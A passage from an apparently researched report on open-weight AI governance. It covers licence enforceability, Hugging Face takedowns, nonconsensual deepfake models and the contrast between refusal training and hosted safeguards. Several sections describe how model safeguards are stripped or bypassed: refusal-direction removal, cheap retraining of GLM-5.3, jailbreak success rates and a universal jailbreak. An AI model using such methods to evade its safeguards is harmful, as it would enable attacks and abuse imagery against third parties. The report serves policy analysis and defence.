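McDuff and colleagues suggest that developers hesitate because the clauses are not standardised and courts have not tested them. A permissive licence also spares users a legal review, so a company may pass over a restricted model when strong rivals are available on simpler terms. Someone who writes malware with Gemma 4 still breaks the law in most countries, but the Apache licence gives Google no separate claim for misuse.

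Some new licences are not permissive, but their restrictions may be commercial rather than aimed at preventing harm. Moonshot published Kimi K3 under a custom licence that allows use, modification and distribution. According to TechInformed, certain businesses that sell access to the model need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and products above set levels of users or revenue must display its branding. All the conditions TechInformed describes are commercial, although Kimi K3 was the most capable open-weight model for hacking at the time. Llama licences combine commercial restrictions with restrictions aimed at preventing harm. The Llama 2 licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to obtain a further licence, and Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* also has rules on attribution and on naming derived models.

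### Whether a restricted licence can be open source

Most of the software industry uses the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. It forbids discrimination against any field of endeavour, so a licence that bans even one use does not qualify. The organisation's separate definition of open-source AI also requires freedom to use a system for any purpose. In addition, it requires the training code and, where possible, the training data, so Gemma 4's Apache licence alone would not qualify it.

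The RAIL Initiative agrees that these are not open-source licences and says so in capital letters in its FAQ. It still calls them "open" because anyone may use, adapt and sell the model for any purpose the licence does not forbid. In the Open Source Initiative's webinar, which included several RAIL authors, some speakers proposed the term "responsible source" so that "open source" would keep its meaning.

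People also disagree about whether developers should restrict uses at all, which matters more than the dispute over words. The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for users' freedom to control their software, called RAIL licences unethical in April 2026. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* quotes two of its arguments. One is that the licences do not require developers to release the training data or source code that users need to control their own computing. This is true, but it is equally true of MIT and Apache licences, so it isn't an argument against use restrictions in particular. The other is that a restriction also stops people from using a program for the common good. BLOOM's ban on medical advice is a good example.

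Supporters reply that a restriction can work without a lawsuit. Contractor and colleagues expect large organisations to police themselves, because their lawyers check the licence of any software before staff may use it. The OECD's *BigScience OpenRAIL-M License*, an entry in a catalogue of AI governance tools, adds that the flow-down clause extends this deterrent to users of modified versions. The argument is plausible for a hospital or a bank but weak for a criminal who publishes under a false name. If a clause is too broad, the people most likely to obey it are therefore also the most likely to lose a beneficial use. This favours short lists of restrictions with carefully worded exceptions.

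### The AI Act's open-source exemption

The choice of licence also affects developers' duties under the EU's AI Act. The Act excuses developers of general-purpose models from some documentation duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and information on its use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The exemption does not cover models that the Act classes as posing a systemic risk.

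The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 explain which licences qualify. A licence fails if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, limits the number of users or requires a separate commercial licence for certain uses. The Commission is more lenient than the Open Source Initiative about safety restrictions, however. It allows specific, proportionate and non-discriminatory terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights.

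On this reading, a user threshold like Llama 2's would disqualify a licence, whatever its acceptable use policy contained. A ban on malware or on exploiting children should be acceptable. It is harder to predict whether a full OpenRAIL licence would qualify, because some of its clauses cover much more than serious risks. BLOOM's bans on all medical advice and all unlabelled machine-written text would be difficult to defend as proportionate, while StarCoder's narrower medical clause would be easier to defend. A developer who wants to be sure of the exemption can use Apache 2.0 or MIT instead, but would have to give up the use restrictions.

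## Whether use restrictions are enforceable and obeyed

How much a developer gives up by choosing Apache 2.0 over a use-restriction licence depends on whether anyone would have enforced or obeyed the restrictions. To enforce a restriction, the licensor must learn of the forbidden use, identify who is responsible, show that they used its model, establish a legal right and obtain a remedy worth having.

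### Tracing misuse to a person and a model

The licensor of an open-weight model usually learns of misuse only if the user publishes the results or somebody complains. McDuff and colleagues, who support these licences, wrote in May 2025 that tools for tracking adherence were "severely lacking". Code-scanning software can find applications that load StarCoder, for example, but it can't detect whether a customer is using one to write malware.

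A harmful text or image rarely reveals who made it or with which model. McDuff and colleagues hope that fingerprinting and watermarking will eventually help. Fingerprinting can mean training a model to give a secret answer to a secret question, so that its developer can recognise it inside somebody else's product. Watermarking hides a pattern in the model's output. But a licensor can't query a model that someone runs privately, and a watermark identifies the model rather than the person who used it.

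### Whether copyright protects the weights

A licensor who has found a violator still needs an enforceable legal right. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), computer scientist Peter Henderson and law professor Mark Lemley argue that most licensors would have trouble establishing one under US law.

Ordinary software licences depend on copyright. Copying a program without permission infringes the owner's copyright, so the owner can attach conditions to that permission. If copyright does not protect a model's weights, people do not need permission to copy them and have much less reason to accept the licence's terms.

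Henderson and Lemley give two reasons to doubt that copyright protects model weights. First, US copyright requires a human author, and although developers choose the data and the training method, an automated process sets the billions of individual weights. The US Copyright Office has compared a person who prompts an image generator to someone who gives instructions to a commissioned artist, and Henderson and Lemley think the comparison fits training at least as well. Second, copyright excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are arguably just a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

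Like model weights, object code (the ones and zeros of a finished program) is not written by hand, yet copyright protects it. Henderson and Lemley argue that weights differ because object code is a translation of source code that programmers wrote, and weights have no such original. A developer might instead claim the weights as a compilation of its training data. But scraping whatever is available takes little creativity, and companies facing lawsuits over training data would hardly want to argue that their models contain it. Copyright probably does protect the software published with a model, but users can easily run the weights with other software.

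As of August 2026, no court had settled the question, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026). The paper describes protection as unlikely, but relies on Henderson and Lemley for that view.

### Conditions and promises

Even if copyright protects the weights, a forbidden use may not infringe it. US courts distinguish a condition, which limits the permission, from a covenant, which is a promise the user makes in return. A user who breaks a condition may be infringing copyright, and a court can order them to stop, but breaking a covenant is only a breach of contract. The usual remedy for that is compensation for the licensor's loss, and the developer of a free model loses little money when someone uses it to harass a third person.

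The leading case is *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). A developer of free model-railway software sued a company that had used his files without the credits his licence required. A federal appeals court held that such terms can be enforceable copyright conditions even when the software is free. StarCoder's licence likewise grants rights on the condition that users obey its restrictions.

Calling a use restriction a condition may not be enough to make breaking it copyright infringement. The duty in *Jacobsen* concerned how people copy and distribute the software, which copyright law covers directly. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), another appeals court required a link between the broken term and the owner's rights under copyright. A ban on disinformation governs what people do with a model's output, so a court might treat it as a covenant (a contractual promise) even if the licence calls it a condition.

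### Whether the user agreed to a contract

A licensor can bring a contract claim without relying on copyright, but only against someone who agreed to the terms. Meta makes people accept its terms before they download Llama from the official pages, and US courts usually treat this kind of click as agreement. But others often upload copies with the licence changed or left out, and a person who downloads such a copy has not agreed to the original terms. The uploader may have broken a flow-down clause, which requires them to pass the terms on. That gives the licensor a claim against the uploader but not against everyone who used the copy.

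Federal copyright law can also override, or "preempt", a contract claim that would give someone copyright-like control over copying that the law itself withholds. Courts disagree about how broadly preemption applies. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), one appeals court enforced a ban on commercial use of a database, reasoning that a contract binds only the people who made it. In 2022, another rejected a claim by the website Genius that Google had broken the site's terms by copying song lyrics from it, partly because Genius was trying to control the copying of lyrics it did not own.

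Preemption most threatens clauses that forbid using a model to build a competitor. Henderson and Lemley think restrictions on harmful use have a better chance, because a ban on impersonation, for example, protects people's privacy and reputation and has little to do with copying. They expect some specific restrictions to survive in some courts, as long as the user actually accepted the contract. They therefore conclude that enforcement is doubtful but not impossible.

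Other laws offer little help. In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the main federal law against computer hacking, so breaking a website's rules is no longer enough to violate it. Henderson and Lemley doubt that a court would treat fine-tuning away a model's refusals as hacking, since the person doing it already has lawful access to all the weights.

Developers may also avoid suing over licence violations because they fear the consequences of winning. Many trained their models on scraped web pages, sometimes against the websites' terms, and a ruling that strengthens terms of use could help those websites sue them. BigCode would make a more sympathetic plaintiff because it selected permissively licensed code and let programmers opt out, but a research collaboration is less able to pay for a test case.

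### The enforcement record

As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over a responsible-use restriction, despite plenty of opportunities. For example, people had used Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of real people without their consent, although its licence forbids harassment. In May 2025, McDuff and colleagues still described these clauses as untested in court. Neither account covers 2026, and both may leave out private warnings or quiet takedowns.

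The best-known takedown campaign was meant to control distribution, not to stop a particular harmful use. In March 2023 Meta sent copyright notices about unofficial copies of its first Llama model, but it gave up as the copies spread and recipients began to contest the notices. Such notices are open to challenge because they allege copyright infringement, and whether copyright protects model weights is unsettled.

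Public authorities can act against harmful uses of a model without relying on its licence. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used modified open models to make sexual images without consent. The suit relied on California's law against unfair business practices, so the city did not have to prove that anyone owned the weights or had accepted a licence. Henderson and Lemley prefer this route, arguing that legislatures should decide which uses of AI to forbid because developers write their terms alone and may put their own interests first.

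California's AI Transparency Act backs a licence term with a statutory duty. Developers covered by the Act must require licensees, by contract, to keep the feature that marks output as machine-made. If a developer learns that a licensee has disabled the feature, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. The licensee must then stop using the system, a duty that comes from the Act and does not depend on copyright. But the developer must first learn of the change, which is hard when the licensee runs the model privately.

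### Llama and the Chinese military

A licensor may be able to do little about a breach of an open model's use policy, even when the facts are public. In the most prominent known case, Reuters reported on November 1, 2024, that Chinese researchers had built a military tool called ChatBIT on one of Meta's Llama models. According to the Japan Times (2024), six researchers from three institutions had described the tool in a paper that June. Two of the institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army. The tool was meant to gather and process intelligence and support operational decisions. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 100,000 military conversations, according to The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*.

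Meta responded that military use violates its terms. The company needed little investigation to establish who had used the model, because the researchers' paper identified both them and the model. But Meta could not withdraw a model they had downloaded, and a judgment from a US court would have little force against a military institute in China.

The researchers may not have accepted the terms. The Japan Times names the model as Llama 2 13B, while The Decoder calls it Llama-13B, the name of a model from the first series. Unofficial copies of the first Llama were circulating in 2023, and anyone who used one may never have agreed to any terms.

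Within days of the Reuters report, Meta announced that US government agencies and contractors working on national security could use Llama. A licensor can grant such exceptions, and the RAIL Initiative tells people who want a restriction lifted to ask the model's author for a separate licence. The ban on military use therefore let Meta choose which armed forces had permission to use Llama, but never guaranteed that Llama would stay out of military systems. Meta's choice mattered mainly to American contractors, who have reason to respect a licence.

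### The case for licences that nobody takes to court

Supporters of use-restriction licences do not rely mainly on lawsuits, and the RAIL Initiative regards going to court as the exception. It describes a licence as a statement of how the licensor would like people to use a model. It advises a licensor who finds a violation to write to the user first, since it may be an honest mistake. If that fails and the offending copy is on a public platform, the licensor can ask the platform to remove it.

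Contractor and colleagues also expect licences to influence norms, because a restriction signals that the developer takes its ethical responsibilities seriously. McDuff and colleagues added in 2024 that a licence can address the weaknesses of a specific model, as in the image-captioning example, which a general law can't easily do.

Henderson and Lemley accept part of this argument. They cite research showing that people feel obliged to keep contracts even when those contracts are legally unenforceable, and they expect some companies to comply to avoid a long lawsuit. Legal uncertainty can help the licensor, because a company can't be sure it would win. They also see a use for licences that prohibit hate speech, much of which the US government cannot constitutionally ban.

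Henderson and Lemley worry most that the people who obey use restrictions will be those who mean no harm. Llama 3.2's terms forbid removing its safety measures and make no exception for good-faith research. The clause may discourage a university team from testing how easily a criminal could remove those measures, but it won't discourage the criminal. They also fear that policymakers will rely on a protection that does not exist. When McDuff and colleagues returned to the subject in 2025, they listed Henderson and Lemley's article as further reading but did not answer its legal argument.

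### What happens to restrictions downstream

Norms can enforce use restrictions in place of lawsuits only if people know about the restrictions. Several studies have checked whether developers keep licence labels when they build on existing datasets or models.

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, collected licence data on 364,917 datasets and 1.6 million models. They then searched GitHub for applications that used any of 9,112 popular models and kept only those whose code loaded the model. This left 136,375 repositories and 6,999 models. They classed 35.5% of 362,424 links between a model and an application as violations of the model's licence. In 85% of these violations, the model had a licence written for machine learning, such as OpenRAIL or Llama's, and the application had a permissive one.

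*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same research group, traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. The table shows how often an application kept the model's type of licence. A copyleft licence requires anyone who shares a modified version to use the same or a compatible licence.

| Model's licence | Kept by applications, 2025 study | Kept by applications, 2026 study |
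|---|---:|---:|
| Permissive | 91.9% | – |
| Copyleft | 25.3% | 39.0% |
| Machine-learning licence | 0.4% | 4.2% |

The 0.4% and 4.2% figures come from different samples, so the rise does not mean that compliance improved. The 2026 study could include only models whose developers declare their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face. Among applications built on StarCoder, 321 had a known licence, and 314 of those had dropped StarCoder's licence label.

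These figures probably overstate the number of legal breaches. Flow-down clauses bind distributors, but many applications on GitHub contain only a line of code that fetches the weights from Hugging Face. The original licence still applies there, and the application's own licence covers only the developer's code. The software Jewitt and colleagues used could find a copy of the model's licence among an application's licence files, but not restrictions in a website's terms of service. The result also depends heavily on the rules for deciding which licences conflict. Under a set of rules from the European Commission, only 3.2% of the links were violations. Jewitt and colleagues reply that those rules leave out the special terms of machine-learning licences.

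The evidence from modified models is harder to dismiss, because anyone who uploads one is distributing weights. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) compared the licences of models on Hugging Face with those of the models they came from. When a model derived from Gemma had a different licence, the new licence was most often a permissive one, Apache 2.0 or MIT. Gemma's terms at the time required distributors to pass on the use restrictions.

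Developers also neglect much easier duties. Permissive licences require little more than including the licence text and keeping the copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that 95.8% of permissively labelled models lacked the licence text. Even when a model had proper notices, only 5.75% of applications preserved them. Most of the loss is therefore probably due to carelessness rather than defiance of the restrictions. In the 2025 study, developers could have resolved 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications by choosing a different licence. Copyleft may survive better because programmers have decades of practice with it and tools that check for it.

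None of these studies measured forbidden uses. Whether an application's licence includes the model's restrictions doesn't show whether the application breaks them, for example by producing spam. But a person who reads only the application's licence will usually find no mention of the model's restrictions, so they can't be influenced by them unless they have heard of them elsewhere.

### Whom a licence can influence

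Organisations whose lawyers check a licence first are the most likely to obey it and the easiest to sue. A defence contractor or an insurance company, for example, has usually accepted the terms in its own name and has money and a reputation to lose.

Use restrictions can also influence small developers who drop a licence label without noticing, but only if someone tells them about the restrictions. Jewitt and colleagues recommend that Hugging Face and GitHub show the licences of everything a model or application is built on and warn about conflicts. They advise licensors who need people to comply to add a contract or control who can download the files, because downstream developers so rarely keep the label.

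Better labels won't stop a fraudster or a foreign military laboratory, but if either publishes a modified version, the licence gives the developer a reason to ask the hosting platform to take it down.

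## Access gates and takedowns on hosting platforms

Hugging Face lets publishers decide who may download a model or dataset, and it removes material that breaks its own rules. Neither access restrictions nor removals affect copies stored elsewhere.

### How a download gate works

Anyone can download most files on Hugging Face without an account. If a publisher turns on access requests, visitors must log in and agree to share their username and email address with the publisher, who can also ask for details such as their employer or plans. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, access always goes to individuals rather than whole organisations, and publishers often use gates to let researchers try a model early.

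Hugging Face approves access requests automatically by default, so everyone who agrees to the terms gets the files at once. This kind of gate makes people see the licence, which helps a licensor who later has to prove that a user accepted it, and gives the publisher a list of people to warn about a serious fault. But it won't stop anyone with a throwaway email address. Under manual review, the publisher considers each request and can refuse it.

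BigCode approves requests for The Stack automatically but manually reviews requests for its samples of marked personal data. Meta's help page *Hugging Face* says that the review of a request for Llama may take a few days after the user accepts the licence. Hugging Face generally leaves these decisions to the publisher, and a refused user can look for other models, according to a reply in the forum thread *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*.

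Manual review can exclude people with good reasons for asking. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, a user called hallowheart asks Meta to reconsider its refusal of access to SAM 3, a model that picks out objects in images. The user says they are affiliated with the Harbin Institute of Technology and want the model for non-commercial robotics research. Meta may have had a sound reason for refusing, but the post mentions none, and the user asks what further information would help.

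### Why one copy defeats a gate

A gate fails as soon as one approved person posts the files publicly. If each approved person independently has a one in a thousand chance of doing this, the chance of at least one public copy is 2% with 20 approved people, 63% with 1,000 and over 99% with 5,000. Manual review can lower the individual risk by admitting only people with a reputation to lose, but a popular model has so many users that even a tiny risk per person is too high. Meta intended the first Llama for approved researchers, but unofficial copies were circulating within weeks. Gates therefore suit material that few people need, such as BigCode's samples.

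### What Hugging Face's policy forbids

Once a copy is public, the remaining control is the host's power to take it down. Hugging Face's content policy covers models and datasets as well as comments. It can respond to a violation by removing the material, disabling access to it, or suspending or closing the account. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, found the April 10, 2025 version of the policy still in place in October 2026.

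The policy bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content meant to generate malicious code, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. It also bans sexual content that involves minors, is used for harassment, or is created without explicit consent, according to ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*.

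These rules were written for finished content and are hard to apply to models. It is usually clear whether a photograph shows a particular person naked, but a model may produce thousands of harmless images and one abusive one, depending on the user. Because the hacking rule uses the word "designed", it depends on the maker's purpose. One clause goes further and requires uploaders to minimise the risk that others could use their material to generate child abuse or pro-terror content. ConductAtlas labels this as a duty for Australian users.

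The code-hosting platform GitHub bans projects that "encourage, promote, support, or suggest in any way" the use of AI tools to make sexual images of people without their consent. It also considers how a project is configured and marketed, so the ban also covers general-purpose tools whose instructions hint at this use.

Hugging Face's rule on real people seems to have become narrower. Its *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) called consent a core value and applied it to how people's identities are represented. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) quote a clause from that period banning content, sexual or not, published "without the explicit consent of the people represented". By July 2025, 404 Media could find nothing in the policy that explicitly forbade models of real people (*Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*).

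Enforcement depends partly on reports from users. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, reporting a repository opens a public discussion. That suits a dispute about a mislabelled dataset, but a woman who finds a model made to produce sexual images of her may not want to draw attention to it.

### Models that no longer refuse

*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face had tags indicating removed safeguards in July 2026, about 0.2% of the 2.9 million models on the site. Uploaders add the tags, so the count omits untagged modified models and may include many versions of the same model. It also doesn't show how capable the models are or how many people use them.

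Many models modified to refuse fewer requests rely on work by Arditi and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that a single direction in a model's internal activations could determine whether it refused a request. Removing that direction made the model much more willing to answer.

In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a modified model whose uploader had advertised it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered other models described as unrestricted. One was behind a download gate, so people who remove a developer's safeguards may impose conditions of their own. Other uploaders advertised models for attacks, and one claimed to have tested a model on writing ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

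The policy gives Hugging Face a reason to treat some of these models differently. A model that answers every request is not necessarily designed for attacks, since it can also help a novelist or a chemist whom the original model refused by mistake. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing refusals, says that removing them turns a model into "an answering machine". According to 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, a Taiwanese report on the article, Weidmann says most demand comes from legitimate research. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, agrees that unrestricted models help defenders investigate flaws. But this argument does not apply to models advertised in their own descriptions as helping with attacks.

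Woodward nonetheless objects to their mass distribution, because a ready-made download also serves people who could not remove the safeguards themselves. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits do not justify the risk. Arditi is torn, and 何 reports that he wants researchers to look for ways to customise models while leaving some safeguards in place.

Taking down modified copies of a model is more useful when the original refuses more harmful requests. Anthropic found in September 2026 that GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and that it complied with every harmful request in a separate test once its safeguards were removed. For a model like this, removing modified copies from a popular site would at least inconvenience unskilled attackers. Removing modified copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro would achieve much less, because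 the original refused none of AISI's hacking tasks.

A rule that depends on how uploaders describe their models is also easy to evade. Hugging Face may have removed the October model because its purpose was clear from its name. If so, the uploader could give the next version a neutral name.

### Models of real people

The same problem is older and better documented for sexual deepfakes. Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute studied Civitai, a site where people share image generators. They found 34,439 models tagged as depicting real people, which users had downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. Four-fifths were LoRA add-ons, which adapt a generator such as Stable Diffusion to one person's appearance. Making one took as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

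In a closer study of about 2,000 such models from both sites, 96% depicted women. Not all the women were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram. Hawkins and colleagues judged the models by their names, tags and descriptions and generated no images, so the study can't show how many people used them for pornography. Only 14.5% of the models on Civitai had the tag "sexy", and far fewer had an explicitly sexual tag. But uploaders had reason to hide a sexual purpose, because the site banned sexual images of real people.

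Hawkins and colleagues also searched both sites for versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer open-weight image generator, and counted those made to depict a real person.

| Original model | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stable Diffusion | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) | 799 of 7,119 (11%) |
| Flux | 186 of 1,286 (14.5%) | 1,085 of 3,072 (35%) |

The comparison exaggerates the difference between the sites, because the Civitai sample contains only LoRA add-ons, the type people mostly use for deepfakes. Still, Civitai was clearly the main source at the end of 2024. Its rules applied to the pictures on its pages, so an uploader could offer a model suited to pornography as long as the sample images were decent.

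A few people supplied many of the models. One of the 2,804 uploaders had posted 975 models, while half had posted only one. Hawkins and colleagues therefore recommend banning prolific uploaders as well as deleting models. Money seems to have been a minor motive, since users tipped roughly $1,500 in total for all these models.

Civitai enforced its rules on children much more actively. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for CSAM, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models made for realistic pictures of minors. A host that checks uploads instead of waiting for complaints can therefore keep a category of models largely out of public view.

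In May 2025 Civitai banned all models of real people because of pressure from payment companies. Civitai needed these companies to collect money from its users, which gave them leverage that no licensor had. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models.

404 Media reports that hundreds of people organised to save the models and by July had re-uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face under names that did not reveal who they depicted. That is about a tenth of the deleted models, so the ban made most of them harder to find, although people may have saved the most popular ones first or uploaded others elsewhere.

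Giving a model a neutral name hides it from a search for celebrity names but does not change the file. Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models includes each file's cryptographic hash, so Hugging Face could check for exact copies, much as LAION checked for known abuse images. An uploader could evade the check by altering the file slightly, though many people who re-upload thousands of files in batches might not bother.

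Some uploaders did not hide what their models were for. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of models with explicit file names for making pornographic images of female celebrities. In June 2026 Shakeel Hashim reported in the same publication that Hugging Face hosted nudification tools targeting a former member of Donald Trump's cabinet and other senior US politicians. Such tools alter a photograph to make a clothed person appear naked.

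### Tools that run on the site

Hugging Face also hosts Spaces, small applications that let visitors run a model in the browser without downloading it. The company can check what a Space produces or shut it down, so it has far more control over Spaces than over weights that users have downloaded.

For *Unmoderated by Design*, a report by the European non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) used a language model to review the code of the most-liked image and video Spaces. Only 3% checked their output, mostly with the Stable Diffusion filter, and none checked the user's request or photograph. The researchers then gave nine of the leading image-editing models an artificial picture of a woman and a plain request to undress her, and seven complied.

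The nine image editors tested can't represent the site's 2.9 million models, many of which do not produce images at all, although Moon (2026), in *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*, describes the result as covering the majority of the site's models. The test is informative about the tools a visitor is most likely to try.

To see what people ask for, AI Forensics set up its own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week, the Spaces received 1,081 different requests, 73% of them sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% sought to undress or sexualise the person in the photograph, and 6.7%, or about 50, targeted a minor. Only 3.6% of all requests involved a recognisable person, so celebrity models are a small part of the problem.

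Bouchaud and Semenzin call 73% a lower bound because they had not advertised the Spaces for sexual use, but this is doubtful. They did not record accounts, and users who got errors may have reworded their requests several times, so a few people could account for much of the total. Even a much lower share, though, would justify checking requests on a free public service.

*Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Sarah El Haïry, France's high commissioner for children, referred the findings to the European Commission, the police reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom. *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that the Commission was examining the findings and pointed to the Digital Services Act and the AI Act.

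### The EU's ban and British law

Since December 2, 2026, the AI Act has banned two kinds of AI system from the EU market. Bouchaud and Semenzin describe the ban as covering systems designed to create sexual or intimate images of people without their consent, and systems that lack reasonable safeguards against producing them. The ban also covers AI-generated CSAM, and it applies to both the companies that develop these systems and the people who use them to make such images.

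Stan (2026) argues in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that a ban on apps will miss the tools on Hugging Face. The rule on safeguards partly addresses this concern, because a developer can break it without advertising a nudification app. An image-editing Space that undresses people on request looks like a clear violation. Weights and LoRA add-ons are harder to classify, since the AI Act distinguishes a model from a system built with it. A developer of open weights also can't ensure that recipients keep a safeguard switched on.

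The ban's effect on hosts is less certain. The person who creates a Hugging Face Space chooses the model and writes the code, while Hugging Face supplies the computers. Regulators may have to decide whether supplying them makes Hugging Face responsible under the AI Act. The Digital Services Act requires hosts to act on notices of illegal content, but a host that relies on notices can miss thousands of models with uninformative names.

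Britain's Online Safety Act prohibits sharing sexual deepfakes, and Hawkins and colleagues note criticism that it did not prohibit creating them. For images of children, the British government's Crime and Policing Bill of 2025 also targeted the tools. It contained an offence of making, possessing or supplying an image generator made or adapted to create child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. This lets the police act against someone who holds such a model, even if they find no images. Like Hugging Face's rule on hacking tools, the offence depends on what somebody made or adapted the model to do, so it would be much harder to apply to a general-purpose generator that can also produce such images.

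## Comparison with safety training and hosted-service controls

Hugging Face can switch off a Space because the model runs on its computers. A company that offers a model only through its own servers has the same control over everyone who uses it. A publisher of open weights instead depends on what it can build into the model, usually by training it on harmful requests paired with refusals.

### How durable refusal training is

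In late August 2026 Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3, which refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests. Researchers at Anthropic then modified the model so that it refused only 2% to 12% of such requests and did as well as before on science questions, as Vonk (2026) reports in *Open weights, no brakes*. They spent about $4,400 on computing, and Anthropic estimated that an experienced team would need about $1,200. Other people put modified versions online within days of the release. Running GLM-5.3 takes data-centre hardware, which a hobbyist would have to rent.

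Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the attacks never succeeded against their company's Claude models with safeguards on. According to Vonk, however, they could try only one of the three techniques on Claude, the one that succeeded 64% of the time on GLM-5.3. The other two require more control over the model than Anthropic's service gives its customers. Claude's advantage therefore comes partly from better safeguards and partly from hosting.

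Anthropic competes with Z.AI, and Vonk notes that the finding suits Anthropic's business. But Z.AI accepts the general point. In the framework it wrote with Concordia AI, Tse and colleagues state that a small amount of further training can undo safety training. They also cite evidence that the "safety gap", the difference in a model's dangerous ability with and without its safeguards, widens as models grow.

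Some developers put little effort into training models to refuse harmful requests to begin with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes tests by the non-profit SaferAI in which Z.AI's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits. Z.AI may have improved refusal training for the model's successor, GLM-5.3, but the tests differ too much to be sure.

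Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove, with modest results. In a talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Stephen Casper estimated that current techniques resist a couple of hundred steps of hostile retraining at best. WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that removing guardrails, which used to take time and deep expertise, became far more accessible in 2026.

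### What a hosted service adds

A hosted model can have refusal training too, but the company also adds checks outside the model that the user cannot access. An input classifier screens each request before the model processes it, and an output classifier screens the answer before the user sees it. Monitoring software looks for patterns across many requests, and the company can ban an account or demand proof of identity. If the checks prove weak, the company can change them for all users at once or withdraw the model.

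Anthropic's Fable 5, a restricted build of the more capable Mythos 5 released in June 2026, applies such checks to hacking requests. Anthropic divides sensitive security requests into prohibited uses, such as attacks on the internet's backbone, and high-risk dual uses, such as gaining extra privileges on a computer, which professionals do in ordinary security tests. Some prohibited activities are also routine for defenders, but Anthropic bans them because they are common in real attacks and could do great harm.

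When the classifiers flag a request, it goes to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, and the user can see the switch. Anthropic at first used invisible safeguards for some other requests. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company said that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them, while invisible ones can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. It apologised and made the safeguards visible. Publishers of open weights do not have this choice, because anyone can study a safeguard that comes with the download.

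Hosting also lets a company choose its customers. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. These defenders had a head start of about four months when GLM-5.3's weights came out. Z.AI's security partners had only two weeks before the company published the weights, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

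### Where hosted controls fail

Hosted controls can fail completely until someone repairs them. Expert testers at AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a single technique that works on many different requests. It produced forbidden hacking content for every malicious query OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version worked. OpenAI could still replace the safeguards for all users, which Z.AI cannot do for GLM-5.3.

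Some companies also let customers fine-tune a hosted model through an API. Tse and colleagues point out that this training can override safeguards even though the customer never receives the weights. The company can inspect the training data or close the service, but it has to notice the problem.

The power to withdraw a model can also hurt lawful users. Two days after Fable 5's release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own non-citizen staff. Tom's Hardware reports that officials cited a technique for bypassing the model's safeguards. According to The Next Web, Anthropic had no practical way to enforce a nationality rule on a shared cloud service, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. A hospital or government that runs downloaded weights is not exposed to such a shutdown.

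### The measures side by side

The table distinguishes ordinary users, hobbyists and well-resourced attackers.

| Measure | Harm addressed | Users it stops | Who can undo it, and at what cost | Correctable after release? | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
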